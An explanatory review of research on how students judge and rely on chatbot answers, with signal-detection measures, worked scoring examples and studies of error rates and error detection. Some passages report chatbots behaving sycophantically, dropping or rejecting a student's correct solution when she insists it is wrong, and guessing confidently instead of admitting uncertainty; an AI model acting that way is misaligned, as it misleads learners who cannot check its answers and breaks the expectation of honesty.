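# How students calibrate trust in chatbot answers, and whether instruction changes it

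## What it means to trust a chatbot the right amount

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The ones students use most, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage a fragment of a word at a time. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites annual surveys of full-time UK undergraduates in which the share using such tools for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 94% in 2026. Many of these students ask about things they do not yet understand, so they often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers now study how far students believe the answers, what they do with them and whether teaching can improve either. Most of the evidence comes from adolescents and undergraduates.

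A chatbot's fluency is a poor guide to its correctness. A model learns how chemistry explanations sound from all the ones in its training text, but the particular fact a student needs may have appeared there once, in garbled form, or never. The model can still produce a plausible sentence. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes the problem partly to training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A chatbot can also hedge, or signal that an answer may be wrong, but nothing guarantees that the answers it hedges are the wrong ones.

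Someone who knows a subject can catch a mistake by comparing the answer with what she already knows, but a novice, who knows too little to check it unaided, has to go by how it looks. For a set of interviews, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, prepared right and wrong explanations of electrical circuits. One right explanation describes loop current as an imagined current flowing around a loop. The wrong version, based on a known student misconception, has it flowing through a single component. Both are short and sound confident, so a student who has not yet studied circuits cannot tell from their style which is right. She could look the term up or ask a teacher, but that takes time, and students often ask a chatbot to save time.

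### Trust and reliance

Trust is a student's belief or feeling that a chatbot's answers are right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the student adopts those answers, and it can differ from trust. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who mostly thought human teachers more reliable than AI. They mostly went to the AI anyway, because it was available late at night and nobody would judge them for asking. One said they knew it made mistakes and still used it "way more than I probably should". Eight volunteers describing their own habits cannot show how common this is, and the researchers did not observe their actual use. Still, the interviews suggest it is risky to infer reliance from a trust questionnaire, or to assume that a lesson which lowers trust will change what students do.

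Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual chance that an answer is right. In a less demanding sense, trust only has to match the chatbot's average accuracy. If a student has learned that a chatbot gets 95 of 100 algebra questions right and trusts it to that extent, her trust is right on average, but she does not know which five answers are wrong. To do better, she would have to trust the chatbot less when an answer is more likely to be wrong, for instance when the question depends on a diagram or when one step of the answer does not follow from the last.

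### Four outcomes and two measures

An answer is right or wrong, and the student adopts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Student adopts it | Student rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot's answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Chatbot's answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a student adopts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that she rejects. Puppart and Aru (2025) use these definitions in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, an experiment with Estonian school students. They also note that a student who sensibly rejects a wrong answer may still give a wrong one of her own. Neither rate measures how many mistakes end up in the homework, because one is calculated only from the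 chatbot's wrong answers and the other only from its right ones. A student with an over-reliance rate of 100% hands in 50 of the chatbot's errors if 50 of its 100 answers are wrong, but only three if three are wrong.

The two rates also mix up two different things about a student. She may be good or bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, and she may lean towards accepting or rejecting whatever she reads. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgments made under uncertainty, separates them:

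d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −[z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d', is zero for a student who accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, and grows as she gets better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is negative for a student who leans towards accepting answers and positive for one who leans towards rejecting them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measures, with the same signs, for people taking advice from AI systems.

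Take a student who accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The z values are 1.64 and −0.84, so d' is about 2.5 and c about −0.4. Now suppose something makes her warier of every answer, and the wariness takes half a unit off both z values. She accepts 87% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. Her over-reliance has more than halved, which looks like progress, but her under-reliance has gone from 5% to 13%. In the formula for d' the two half-units cancel, so it stays at 2.5, while c rises by half a unit to about 0.1. She is no better at spotting errors than before. General suspicion of this kind, where the student asks more of every answer before accepting it, moves c and leaves d' alone. (Throwing out answers by lot is worse. If she discarded a random fifth of what she would otherwise accept, d' would fall to 1.7.)

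People can also lean toward rejecting AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people, from dermatologists to online workers, judged things like skin lesions and deepfakes with advice from an AI system that was wrong in 23% of cases. Participants were asked to decide each case and were not specifically told to look for AI errors. When the AI contradicted them, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong and mostly kept their own answers. A novice who opens a chatbot before trying the problem has no answer of her own to keep, so there is no reason to expect her to resist its advice as much. The rates also cover only disagreements, whereas Puppart and Aru count every wrong answer, so figures from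 the two designs are not directly comparable.

### A hundred answers

To see how many marks a student gains by telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, imagine 100 questions and three students whose own answers are right half the time. For each question, a student either accepts the chatbot's answer or rejects it and answers alone. Tom accepts every answer. Maja rejects a fifth of them at random. Ines accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

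If 50 of the chatbot's 100 answers are right, Tom scores 50. Maja also scores 50, because she keeps 80 answers, 40 of them right, and gets 10 of the other 20 questions right by herself. Ines scores about 69. On average, she keeps 47.5 right answers and rejects 42.5 answers, nearly all of them wrong, then gets half of the rejected questions right by herself.

| | 50 answers right | 95 answers right |
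|---|---|---|
| Tom (accepts everything) | 50 | 95 |
| Maja (rejects a random fifth) | 50 | 86 |
| Ines (accepts 95% of right and 20% of wrong answers) | 69 | 94.6 |

Ines loses her advantage with the better chatbot because, although she detects errors as well as before, there are only five to find. She rejects four of them, along with 4.75 right answers. Each wrong answer she rejects gains her half a mark on average and each right one loses her half a mark, so she finishes slightly behind Tom. A student like Ines would score more by accepting everything once the chatbot is right more than about 94% of the time. The warier student described earlier, who has the same d', would score about one mark more than Ines with the poor chatbot but over three marks less with the good one.

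The example probably overstates how well Ines would do. It assumes that she has an even chance on the questions the chatbot gets wrong, but questions that are hard for the chatbot tend to be hard for people too. Berger and colleagues found that when a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, a second person working independently sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. But a student who can check a doubtful answer in a textbook does better than a coin flip, and if she doubts a correct answer, she loses some time but no marks.

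Accurate chatbots therefore make blind acceptance look close to optimal when judged only by task scores. The case for calibration rests instead on the consequences of the remaining errors and on what students learn. Tom hands in five wrong answers, all from the chatbot, and doesn't know which they are. Ines hands in slightly more, but only one of hers came from the chatbot. The others are among the nine or so questions where she overruled it, so she knows where to look. This hardly matters on a worksheet, but it matters a good deal when the mistake is a drug dose or a misconception on which the next topic builds. Tom's 95 also reflects the chatbot's accuracy, and in an exam without it he would be back to 50 unless he had learned something along the way.

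### How often chatbots are wrong on schoolwork

Which column of the table applies to a student depends on the model, the subject and the form of the question. On typed exam questions, the best models are now at the right-hand end. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) reports that when the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT Japan's unified university entrance exam in January 2026, ChatGPT got 97% right across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine. It lost more marks on the University of Tokyo's admission exams, scoring 503 of 550 points in science and 452 of 550 in humanities, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score*. Both totals beat the best human candidates, though ChatGPT missed almost a fifth of the marks in humanities.

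The choice of model can matter more than the subject. Apostolakis and colleagues gave 13 models 200 problems, each with a diagram, on trusses, the jointed frameworks taught in a first engineering mechanics course. In October 2026 they reported error rates from 3% for GPT-6 Astra to 35.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI makes both, so the brand is a poor guide to accuracy. When a simulated student insisted that her correct solution was wrong, models that had solved the same problem themselves rejected her solution in 1.6% to 50% of cases. This is at least partly sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, but the researchers did not test how often the models reject correct work when the student asks neutrally.

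Chatbots tend to do worse on questions that include pictures. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports results on 433 engineering questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 80% right, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little over 70%, but accuracy was much lower on questions with figures. In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used new Chinese high-school exam papers, so the questions could not have been in the models' training data. Leading models did worse when they had to read images of whole pages. GPT-5's score also fell from 79 to 53 out of 100 when the grading covered reasoning and brevity as well as answers. Some of that drop is a penalty for wordiness and should not count as error. But faulty reasoning behind a right answer is a problem for a student trying to learn the method, and grading only the answers misses it.

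Benchmarks can also understate a model's accuracy, because some of the errors they count come from faulty answer keys or grading mistakes. Physics experts found such cases when they reviewed the marked-down answers of three 2026 models for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

Error rates in tutoring conversations are very different from those on exam questions. The lowest comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), in which Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi describe a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google tuned for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages, and a qualified teacher vetted each one before the student saw it. The students knew that their tutors might have AI support, but nobody asked them to look for errors. An audit after the trial found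 five factual errors in the drafts, or 0.14%. One draft gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another told a student that he had picked "Certain" when he had picked "Impossible".

That figure does not carry over to a student alone with a chatbot. The prompt gave LearnLM the correct answer and an explanation, and asked for short Socratic questions, which contain little that could be false. The audit also covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it did not count errors that tutors missed during the lesson. A smaller, more recent check in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) avoids that last problem, because three annotators rated all 146 sampled messages that contained a mathematical claim. Each annotator judged about 97% of the messages correct and at most two wrong, and could not decide on the rest.

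Chatbots appear to perform much worse in less controlled conditions. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) tested a voice tutor, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that watched the learner's screen during programming tasks. When one of the researchers played the student in a quiet room, 15.3% of the tutor's 124 turns contained a factual error, and it missed an existing bug in 15.7% of the turns where there was one to find. When 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 used it in class, after learning from a video that it could be wrong, it missed existing bugs in 61.5% of 603 such turns. The model is a year old and the task is hard, but the gap between the quiet room and the classroom is a reason to be cautious about applying benchmark scores to schools.

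In August 2025, OpenAI published error rates for general use, based on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. GPT-4o made at least one major factual error in 20.6% of its responses, the standard GPT-5 in 11.6%, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering in 4.8%. Chatbots are still unreliable on current affairs. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. For school and college work in late 2026, a reasonable guess is an error rate of a few per cent when a leading model answers a typed, textbook-style question, and up to about a third when a weaker one has to read a diagram.

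### What different studies can show

Surveys are an easy way to measure trust or confidence among many students. In the Boston University statics course that Apostolakis and colleagues describe, 84.2% of students agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct. Finding out whether they could would require a test that includes some wrong solutions.

In a marking task, students label each answer right or wrong, so the researcher can directly compute d' (how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) and c (their bias toward one label). But students know from the instructions that there are errors to find, so the result is closer to what they can do when they try than to what they usually do when doing homework. Experiments in which students solve problems with a chatbot's help are closer to ordinary reliance, especially when nobody mentions errors. However, they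 usually include far more wrong answers than a current chatbot would give. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, half the answers were wrong.

With five wrong answers in 100, one student's over-reliance rate can only move in steps of 20 points, and d' becomes unreliable. The z of 0% or 100% is infinite, so researchers adjust extreme rates. A common adjustment, which appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. If Tom accepts 95 right answers and five wrong ones without looking, his true discrimination is zero, but the adjustment gives him a d' of about 1.2. Planting more errors fixes these measurement problems, but students may learn to distrust the chatbot during the session.

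Recordings and chat logs from real lessons capture chatbot errors at realistic rates, but researchers have to work out afterwards which answers were wrong, and the logs seldom show what the student believed. Measuring effects on learning requires a later test without the chatbot. Testing whether a lesson about chatbots works requires an experiment that assigns students to it at random. Many of these lessons aim to teach AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to use and evaluate them. Researchers have to report how often students accepted right answers as well as wrong ones. If they report only over-reliance, or accepting wrong answers, a class that has become more suspicious of every answer will look like one that has learned to spot mistakes.

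## What students say about trusting and checking chatbots

The latest large surveys of American children focus on chatbot use rather than trust. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on children's online safety, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and found that 65% had used AI in their free time. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, puts the figure for teenagers at 77%, with 47% using AI at least weekly. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 school pupils in the same age range and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Part of the gap may come from wording, because Common Sense Media asked about free time and many children use chatbots for schoolwork.

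How much students use chatbots is a poor measure of how much they trust them. Only 11% of teenage users told Common Sense Media that they enjoy AI "a lot", so many evidently use it for other reasons. They may also use it without believing it, like some of the graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed. A 15-year-old in NPR's story, frightened of failing a chemistry test, kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would still be fine. ChatGPT could not predict that, and he probably wanted reassurance more than a forecast.

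There is less evidence on whether young teenagers check what they read. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, cite a survey by Sublime and Renna of 395 students aged 13 and over. Two-thirds of the 13- to 16-year-olds used language models, but only 20% revised the output, and this share rose with age to as much as 50%. It is hard to tell from these figures how many students checked the answers, since some may have revised the output without checking its facts, and others may have checked it and found nothing to change.

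### Trust and worry

Surveys of older students have measured trust, though the samples are small. *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany* (Fußhöller, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey conducted between May and August 2024. Of the 315 students who started it, 84 finished, and 35 of those (41.7%) agreed that they trust the results ChatGPT provides. Twenty of the 84 had never used it for their medical studies, so the figure combines views based on experience with views based on reputation. The researchers also asked, "What concerns do you have when using ChatGPT?" Of the 75 answers, 55 mentioned incorrect information, but the question presupposes that students have concerns.

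Students who used ChatGPT more also trusted it more (r = 0.37). Trust may lead students to use it more, or using it may build their trust, since most answers are probably right and some of the wrong ones go unnoticed. The survey did not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong on these students' questions, so we can't tell whether 41.7% is too high or too low.

People seem to ask chatbots for facts even when they worry about errors. In February 2025, Terzimehić and colleagues surveyed 776 adults in Germany, with an average age of 31.6. Of these, 678 used language models for learning. Nearly half of these learners were in higher education, and 93% used ChatGPT. From a list of challenges, 460 learners (68%) selected misinformation. 301 learners both expressed concern about misinformation and used chatbots to verify information. The researchers suggest that these people trade accuracy for convenience.

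A simpler reading is that worrying about misinformation makes no difference to whether learners ask chatbots factual questions. In the same survey, 429 learners said they asked such questions. If the worry and the habit were unrelated, about 291 learners would report both, which is close to the researchers' count of 301. This comparison assumes that the researchers based their count on those two answers. It also doesn't show how worried learners treat the answers they get, which they may read more sceptically than other learners do.

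### The errors students remember

Almost all students can describe a chatbot error when given the chance. In *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 students who used ChatGPT, and all of them recalled outdated or hallucinated output. Eight had come across nonexistent references. The interviewer, herself a medical student, explicitly invited negative experiences, which made students more likely to mention errors. Nine found ChatGPT hard to trust without prior knowledge. One said that you need "a bit of an understanding already" to make sure an answer is right. Some avoided it when learning the foundations of a topic, and nine thought it inadequate for questions about treatment guidelines. If they behave as they say, they are adjusting their trust to the kind of question, as calibration requires.

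Ibitoye and Popoola (2026), in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, surveyed 225 undergraduate and graduate students between February and April 2026. They report that 83.87% had received incorrect or confusing answers, but this figure may describe only 31 students. They say that 166 people completed this group of questions, but no whole number out of 166 gives 83.87%. Twenty-six out of 31 does, and the other percentages they give for the group also fit 31. The responses to their open question are more reliable. Among the 103 students who described a situation in which a language model had caused difficulty or confusion, the most common complaint was incorrect, fabricated or contradictory information, with 46 mentions.

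Even if the true figure were 100%, we would learn little from it about how often students notice errors. A student who has asked 500 questions of a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time has received about 15 wrong answers. If she notices only one error in ten, there is still a 78% chance that she has noticed at least one. A student who notices nine in ten is practically certain to have noticed one. Both will probably agree that they have received wrong answers, even though the first student has accepted nearly all the wrong answers she received.

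### How students say they spot errors

The most detailed account comes from Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*. In autumn 2025 they asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university three open questions, the first of which was to describe examples of hallucination they had observed in large language models. Of the 87 comments on what had gone wrong, nearly a quarter concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and invented information was the next most common problem. Students also described code that looked correct but failed when they ran it, and models that kept repeating solutions that had already failed. One student described sycophancy, saying that when given a student's wrong solution, the model reworked the problem the same way because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong".

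Shoufan and Esmaeil doubt that fake references are the most common error. Fake references are easy to catch because a student who searches for the paper will not find it. Code is also easy to check because students can see whether it runs. A flawed explanation of a concept has no such test, and a novice may still believe it when taking the exam. Students therefore report the hallucinations they recognized immediately or soon afterward.

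The second question was "Describe how you identify LLM hallucinations?" Two students said they could not. The others produced 96 usable comments, and just over half described judging the answer by how it looked. These students were suspicious of answers that seemed illogical or unexpected, were too long or too general, or gave no sources. The remaining 46% described verifying the answer. Most of these students compared it with lecture slides, a textbook or a web search, or ran the code. But 30% of the verification comments described asking the same model again, asking it for a source or asking how confident it was. So about a third of all the comments described checking the answer against something outside the chatbot.

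Judging an answer by its appearance will catch nonsense, but the same students complained that chatbots are convincing when they are wrong. A student who holds a misconception is also likely to favour an answer that matches it. Asking again helps somewhat, since an answer that changes each time is probably a guess. But a model that has learned a common mistake can repeat it every time, and a sycophantic model may drop a correct answer as soon as the student sounds doubtful.

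### How students explain them

Shoufan and Esmaeil's third question was "Do you know why LLMs hallucinate? Discuss!" and 52 students attempted it. Most pointed to the way models generate text, often saying that a model predicts the next word from statistical patterns. Several thought a chatbot has to give an answer even when it lacks the knowledge, and one had never seen GPT reply that it had no answer. Their view is close to OpenAI's explanation, that training and testing reward guessing. In another 20 comments, students blamed gaps, errors or bias in the training data. A few blamed vague prompts or bugs in the program.

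Some students thought the model searches a database and invents something when it finds no entry. The researchers call this a misconception, and it does misdescribe how a language model produces text, although many chatbots can now search the web as well. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research showing that models also make mistakes about information that is well represented in their training data. A student who believes that hallucinations only fill gaps would expect errors only on obscure topics, and so would see little risk in a first-year course, where nearly everything is well covered.

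These students were close to finishing a computer engineering degree, so others may well know less. They answered online and unsupervised, so they could have looked up the explanation or asked a chatbot for it. A correct sentence about next-word prediction is therefore weak evidence that a student understands the idea, and even weaker evidence that she uses it when reading a chatbot's answers.

### Four types of reliance among student writers

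In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) uses "reliance" to mean how a student works with AI, not whether the student adopts particular answers. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at a US public university, who rated 20 statements about their own habits from 1 to 7. Hossain then assigned each student to the reliance type on which that student's average score was highest.

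| Type | Share of students | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% | "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources." |
| Instrumental | 30.9% | "I use generative AI tools to rephrase complex sentences in my drafts." |
| Dialogic | 30.4% | "I engage in multiple prompt rounds to co-develop text with AI." |
| Dependent | 4.5% | "I incorporate AI suggestions into drafts with minimal revision." |

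The types are less distinct than they look in the table. Students answered the Instrumental and Dialogic statements so similarly that Hossain's statistical tests did not support treating them as separate types. The Dependent group has only 17 members. Hossain also reports that every student scored at least 5 on one of the four scales. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero reliance scores Hossain describes for the roughly 13% of students who said, in response to an open question, that they refused AI on principle.

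Students who expected AI to help them and valued that help used it more heavily. Those who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to be Strategic. With each extra point on the seven-point literacy scale, the odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic fell by a factor of about nine. Hossain concludes that students' actual AI skills determine which type they belong to. But the literacy scale is also a self-rating, with statements such as "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content." The result therefore shows that students who say they can detect errors also tend to say they verify facts, but not that they can detect errors or that they do verify facts.

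Hossain notices this kind of problem elsewhere in the study. Strategic students rated their writing outcomes lowest, averaging 2.4 out of 7 for quality, compared with 5.2 for Dependent students. But every outcome statement began "I use generative AI tools to", so a student who wrote well without AI would score low. One Strategic student, a mechanical engineer, described checking AI output as "trying to disprove it almost" and going back to the textbook. His description is more informative than his score, though it is still self-reported.

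### Self-rated and tested knowledge

*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) tested what students knew instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. In March and May 2024, 568 American undergraduates, 44% of them in computer science, answered 14 multiple-choice questions on topics such as how language models generate text and what hallucination means. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a chatbot was to get each of 17 tasks right. The researchers ran the same tasks five times each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, converted the success rates to the same scale, and counted a student's rating as an overestimate if it was more than one point too high.

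Students outside science and technology overestimated the chatbots on 36.9% of tasks, compared with 31.5% for other students. For example, 84% of students thought a chatbot was very likely to produce five words that each contain exactly two a's, but the models of the time tended to give words like "banana". Among users of the free ChatGPT, 44% thought it was very likely to correctly name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl, although its training data ended in 2023 and it could not search the web.

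Students who knew more had lower expectations of the chatbots. The share of tasks on which they overestimated the chatbots was about 6 percentage points lower for each additional unit of knowledge score, roughly a standard deviation. That may be better calibration, or it may partly be general pessimism. Computer science students also underestimated the chatbots more often than other students did, on 15% of tasks compared with 12%, as we would expect if they were generally more pessimistic. The specific errors are also out of date, because chatbots have improved so much since 2024 that a student with the same high expectations would now be more accurate without having learned anything.

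*GenAI-101* did not ask students how much they thought they knew, but *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) compared one class's answers to six self-assessment questions with their scores on five test questions. Students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower (r = −0.39), but the p-value of about 0.21 implies a group of only about a dozen, so the true correlation could easily be zero or positive. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures. Students do not always claim to know a lot, and 61 of the 84 German medical students said they were not well acquainted with AI.

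### Why "I usually check" is not a rate

A student who ticks "I usually check the answers" may be thinking of the essay whose references she looked up, not the twenty quick questions she asked the night before. "Check" may mean opening a textbook, rereading the answer or asking the chatbot whether it is sure. She may also know which reply her university would like to see, and Shoufan and Esmaeil's students wrote under their own names on the university's course platform.

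Counting the strategies students volunteer does not show how often they check chatbot answers. Ibitoye and Popoola asked students for the one strategy they had found most effective for getting useful results. Supplying detailed context got 46 mentions and verification got 16, and the researchers conclude that students prompt chatbots well but check them too little. But a student who checks every answer might still name good prompting, because the question was about getting useful results. The example given for the verification category is also a student who uses the chatbot to check their own answers when there is no answer key, which does not involve checking the chatbot's accuracy.

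*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a French workshop study, found that students' scores on self-report questionnaires predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot nor how well they did on the task.

Even if students accurately report how often they check answers, that rate doesn't show how much they over-rely on the chatbot. Suppose a student gets 100 answers, five of them wrong, and compares 60 with her textbook, spotting every error in those 60. If she picks the 60 at random, she will on average catch three errors and miss two, an over-reliance rate of 40%. If her doubts lead her to check all the wrong answers, she will catch all five. If she checks only topics her textbook covers well and the errors are all elsewhere, she will catch none. In each case she could truthfully say she checks 60% of answers, but her over-reliance rate could be anywhere from 0% to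 100%.

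## How well students judge answers when asked to mark them right or wrong

Students' results on marking tasks vary widely. In one study they accepted 8% of the wrong answers, and in others more than half. The students' knowledge of the subject probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Engineering students marking GPT-5.1

For *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students at Duke University. The survey contained four multiple-choice problems, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism, each with an answer and a short rationale from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One solution in each subject was wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the subjects, and the instructions told them not to use AI. The survey also asked students how confident they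 were at detecting AI hallucinations, which gave them good reason to expect some.

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%), so they were more accurate at rejecting hallucinated solutions than at accepting correct ones. The paper's discussion section reports this correctly, but one sentence in the paper states the reverse, contradicting the figures it includes.

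Deutsch and Oca do not report d', which measures how well students tell right answers from wrong ones. Their pooled rates give a d' of about 2.2, which is good discrimination, and a c of about 0.3, which is a slight lean towards rejecting answers. These figures come from only four physics problems. The d' is 2.9 for the two mechanics problems and 1.7 for the two electricity problems, and 12 of the 16 mistaken rejections were on a single electricity problem. Each student also saw only two wrong solutions, which is too few to tell a skilled student from a lucky one.

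Students who used AI more often got fewer verdicts right (ρ = −0.364, p = 0.025). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the score covers all four verdicts, and most of the mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Another possible explanation is that weaker students use AI more.

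Students' confidence also didn't indicate whether their verdicts were right or wrong. They mostly chose the top of a three-point scale either way, and they were highly confident in several of the six cases where they accepted a wrong solution. Students who thought they were good at detecting hallucinations did slightly worse, if anything (ρ = −0.301, p = 0.066). I wouldn't put much weight on either correlation, because there were only 38 students and the score was out of four.

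The wrong solutions reflected errors that the model made repeatedly. Deutsch and Oca had first put each question to GPT-5.1 100 times, using 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test on electricity and magnetism. The model chose the right option in 76.25% of the mechanics runs and 57.12% of the electricity and magnetism runs. On two mechanics questions, it gave the same wrong answer all 100 times. A student who checked those answers by asking again, as some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students do, would have received the same wrong answer.

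These error rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would get typed homework questions wrong, because GPT-5.1 had to read each question from a screenshot and reply with a single letter. *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT got 28 of the inventory's 30 questions right.

### Knowing the answer already

Many of the Duke students could probably have solved the problems themselves, and a study of younger children shows how much that helps in judging answers. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues (2024) had a Pepper robot ask maths questions to 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 at an English primary school. Each pupil wrote down an answer, heard the robot's answer, generated by GPT-3.5, and rated it on a scale of five faces. In each session, ten of the robot's 20 answers were at least partly wrong.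 The pupils soon learned to expect mistakes, because the robot apologised after each one and read out the correct answer.

| | Pupil had solved the problem | Pupil had not solved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rated wrong** | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
| **Right answers rated right** | 497 of 533 (93%) | 101 of 248 (41%) |

Pupils who could not solve a problem still caught most of the errors, but they also failed to accept most of the right answers. If "undecided" counts as not accepting, these figures give a d' (a measure of how well pupils told right answers from wrong ones) of about 2.7 for pupils who had solved the problem and 0.7 for those who had not. It would explain much of this difference if pupils simply compared the robot's answer with their own and called it wrong when the two differed, since that method works well only for pupils whose own answer is right.

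Having solved a problem also does little to help pupils catch bad reasoning in an answer to it. Helal and colleagues counted partly right answers separately, and most of these combined a correct result with a faulty explanation. Pupils who had solved the problem rated 109 of 177 partly right answers as correct.

Comparing answers also fails when the chatbot makes the same mistake as the student. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes Georgia Tech exam questions that asked power engineering students to find, explain and correct the errors in a ChatGPT solution. In autumn 2023, GPT-4's solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, including one value wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o1 made three errors on a similar problem, but only 11 of 30 students found all three, and seven found none.

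o1's most serious error was a design choice that looked reasonable. The task was to keep the power drawn from a source as efficient as possible while the load varied. The model corrected the mismatch perfectly at the two ends of the load's range, but moving those points inward would have halved the worst mismatch. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, reached the same wrong answer and was unsure how to proceed.

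The comparison is loose because the two classes had different problems and neither had a correct ChatGPT solution to judge. It still suggests that the errors a better model makes can be harder to spot. Better models also make fewer errors, and OpenAI's o3, released at the end of that spring term, got both problems essentially right.

All 21 upper secondary students interviewed for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* also said they compared AI answers in science with what they had already learned. One, who had memorised photosynthesis from a textbook, caught a chatbot mixing up its two stages. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, warns that fluent answers may be most persuasive to the students who know least.

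### Physics students in 2023

The first studies of this kind appeared soon after ChatGPT did, when it was much worse at physics. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, analysed ratings from 97 students in Göttingen. For each of three questions, students rated four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had written three of them, all faulty, and the researchers had written the fourth, which was correct. They told the students the survey was about perceptions of ChatGPT, but not which answers were faulty.

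On the two easier questions, students clearly preferred the correct answer, and those who expected to do well on the question in an exam saw a bigger gap between the correct answer and the faulty ones. On the hardest question, which asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass of stirred water, self-rated knowledge made no difference, and students rated a faulty answer about buoyancy almost as highly as the correct one. According to the abstract, they rated the two equally, but in the paper's own test the correct answer scored higher on scientific accuracy. Style alone did not fool students, who on the first question gave the four answers an average of 3.7 out of 5 for language but only 2.6 for accuracy.

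Students in a physics class at a US university accepted more than half of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Ding, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Students’ perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class*, let 40 students regain lost exam marks by asking ChatGPT the questions they had got wrong and saying whether they agreed with its answers. Of 362 answers, 55 (15%) were wrong, and the students agreed with 30 of those. Nineteen of the 40 students agreed with every answer, even though they all had the exam key and the instructions warned them that ChatGPT could make mistakes and asked them to think critically.

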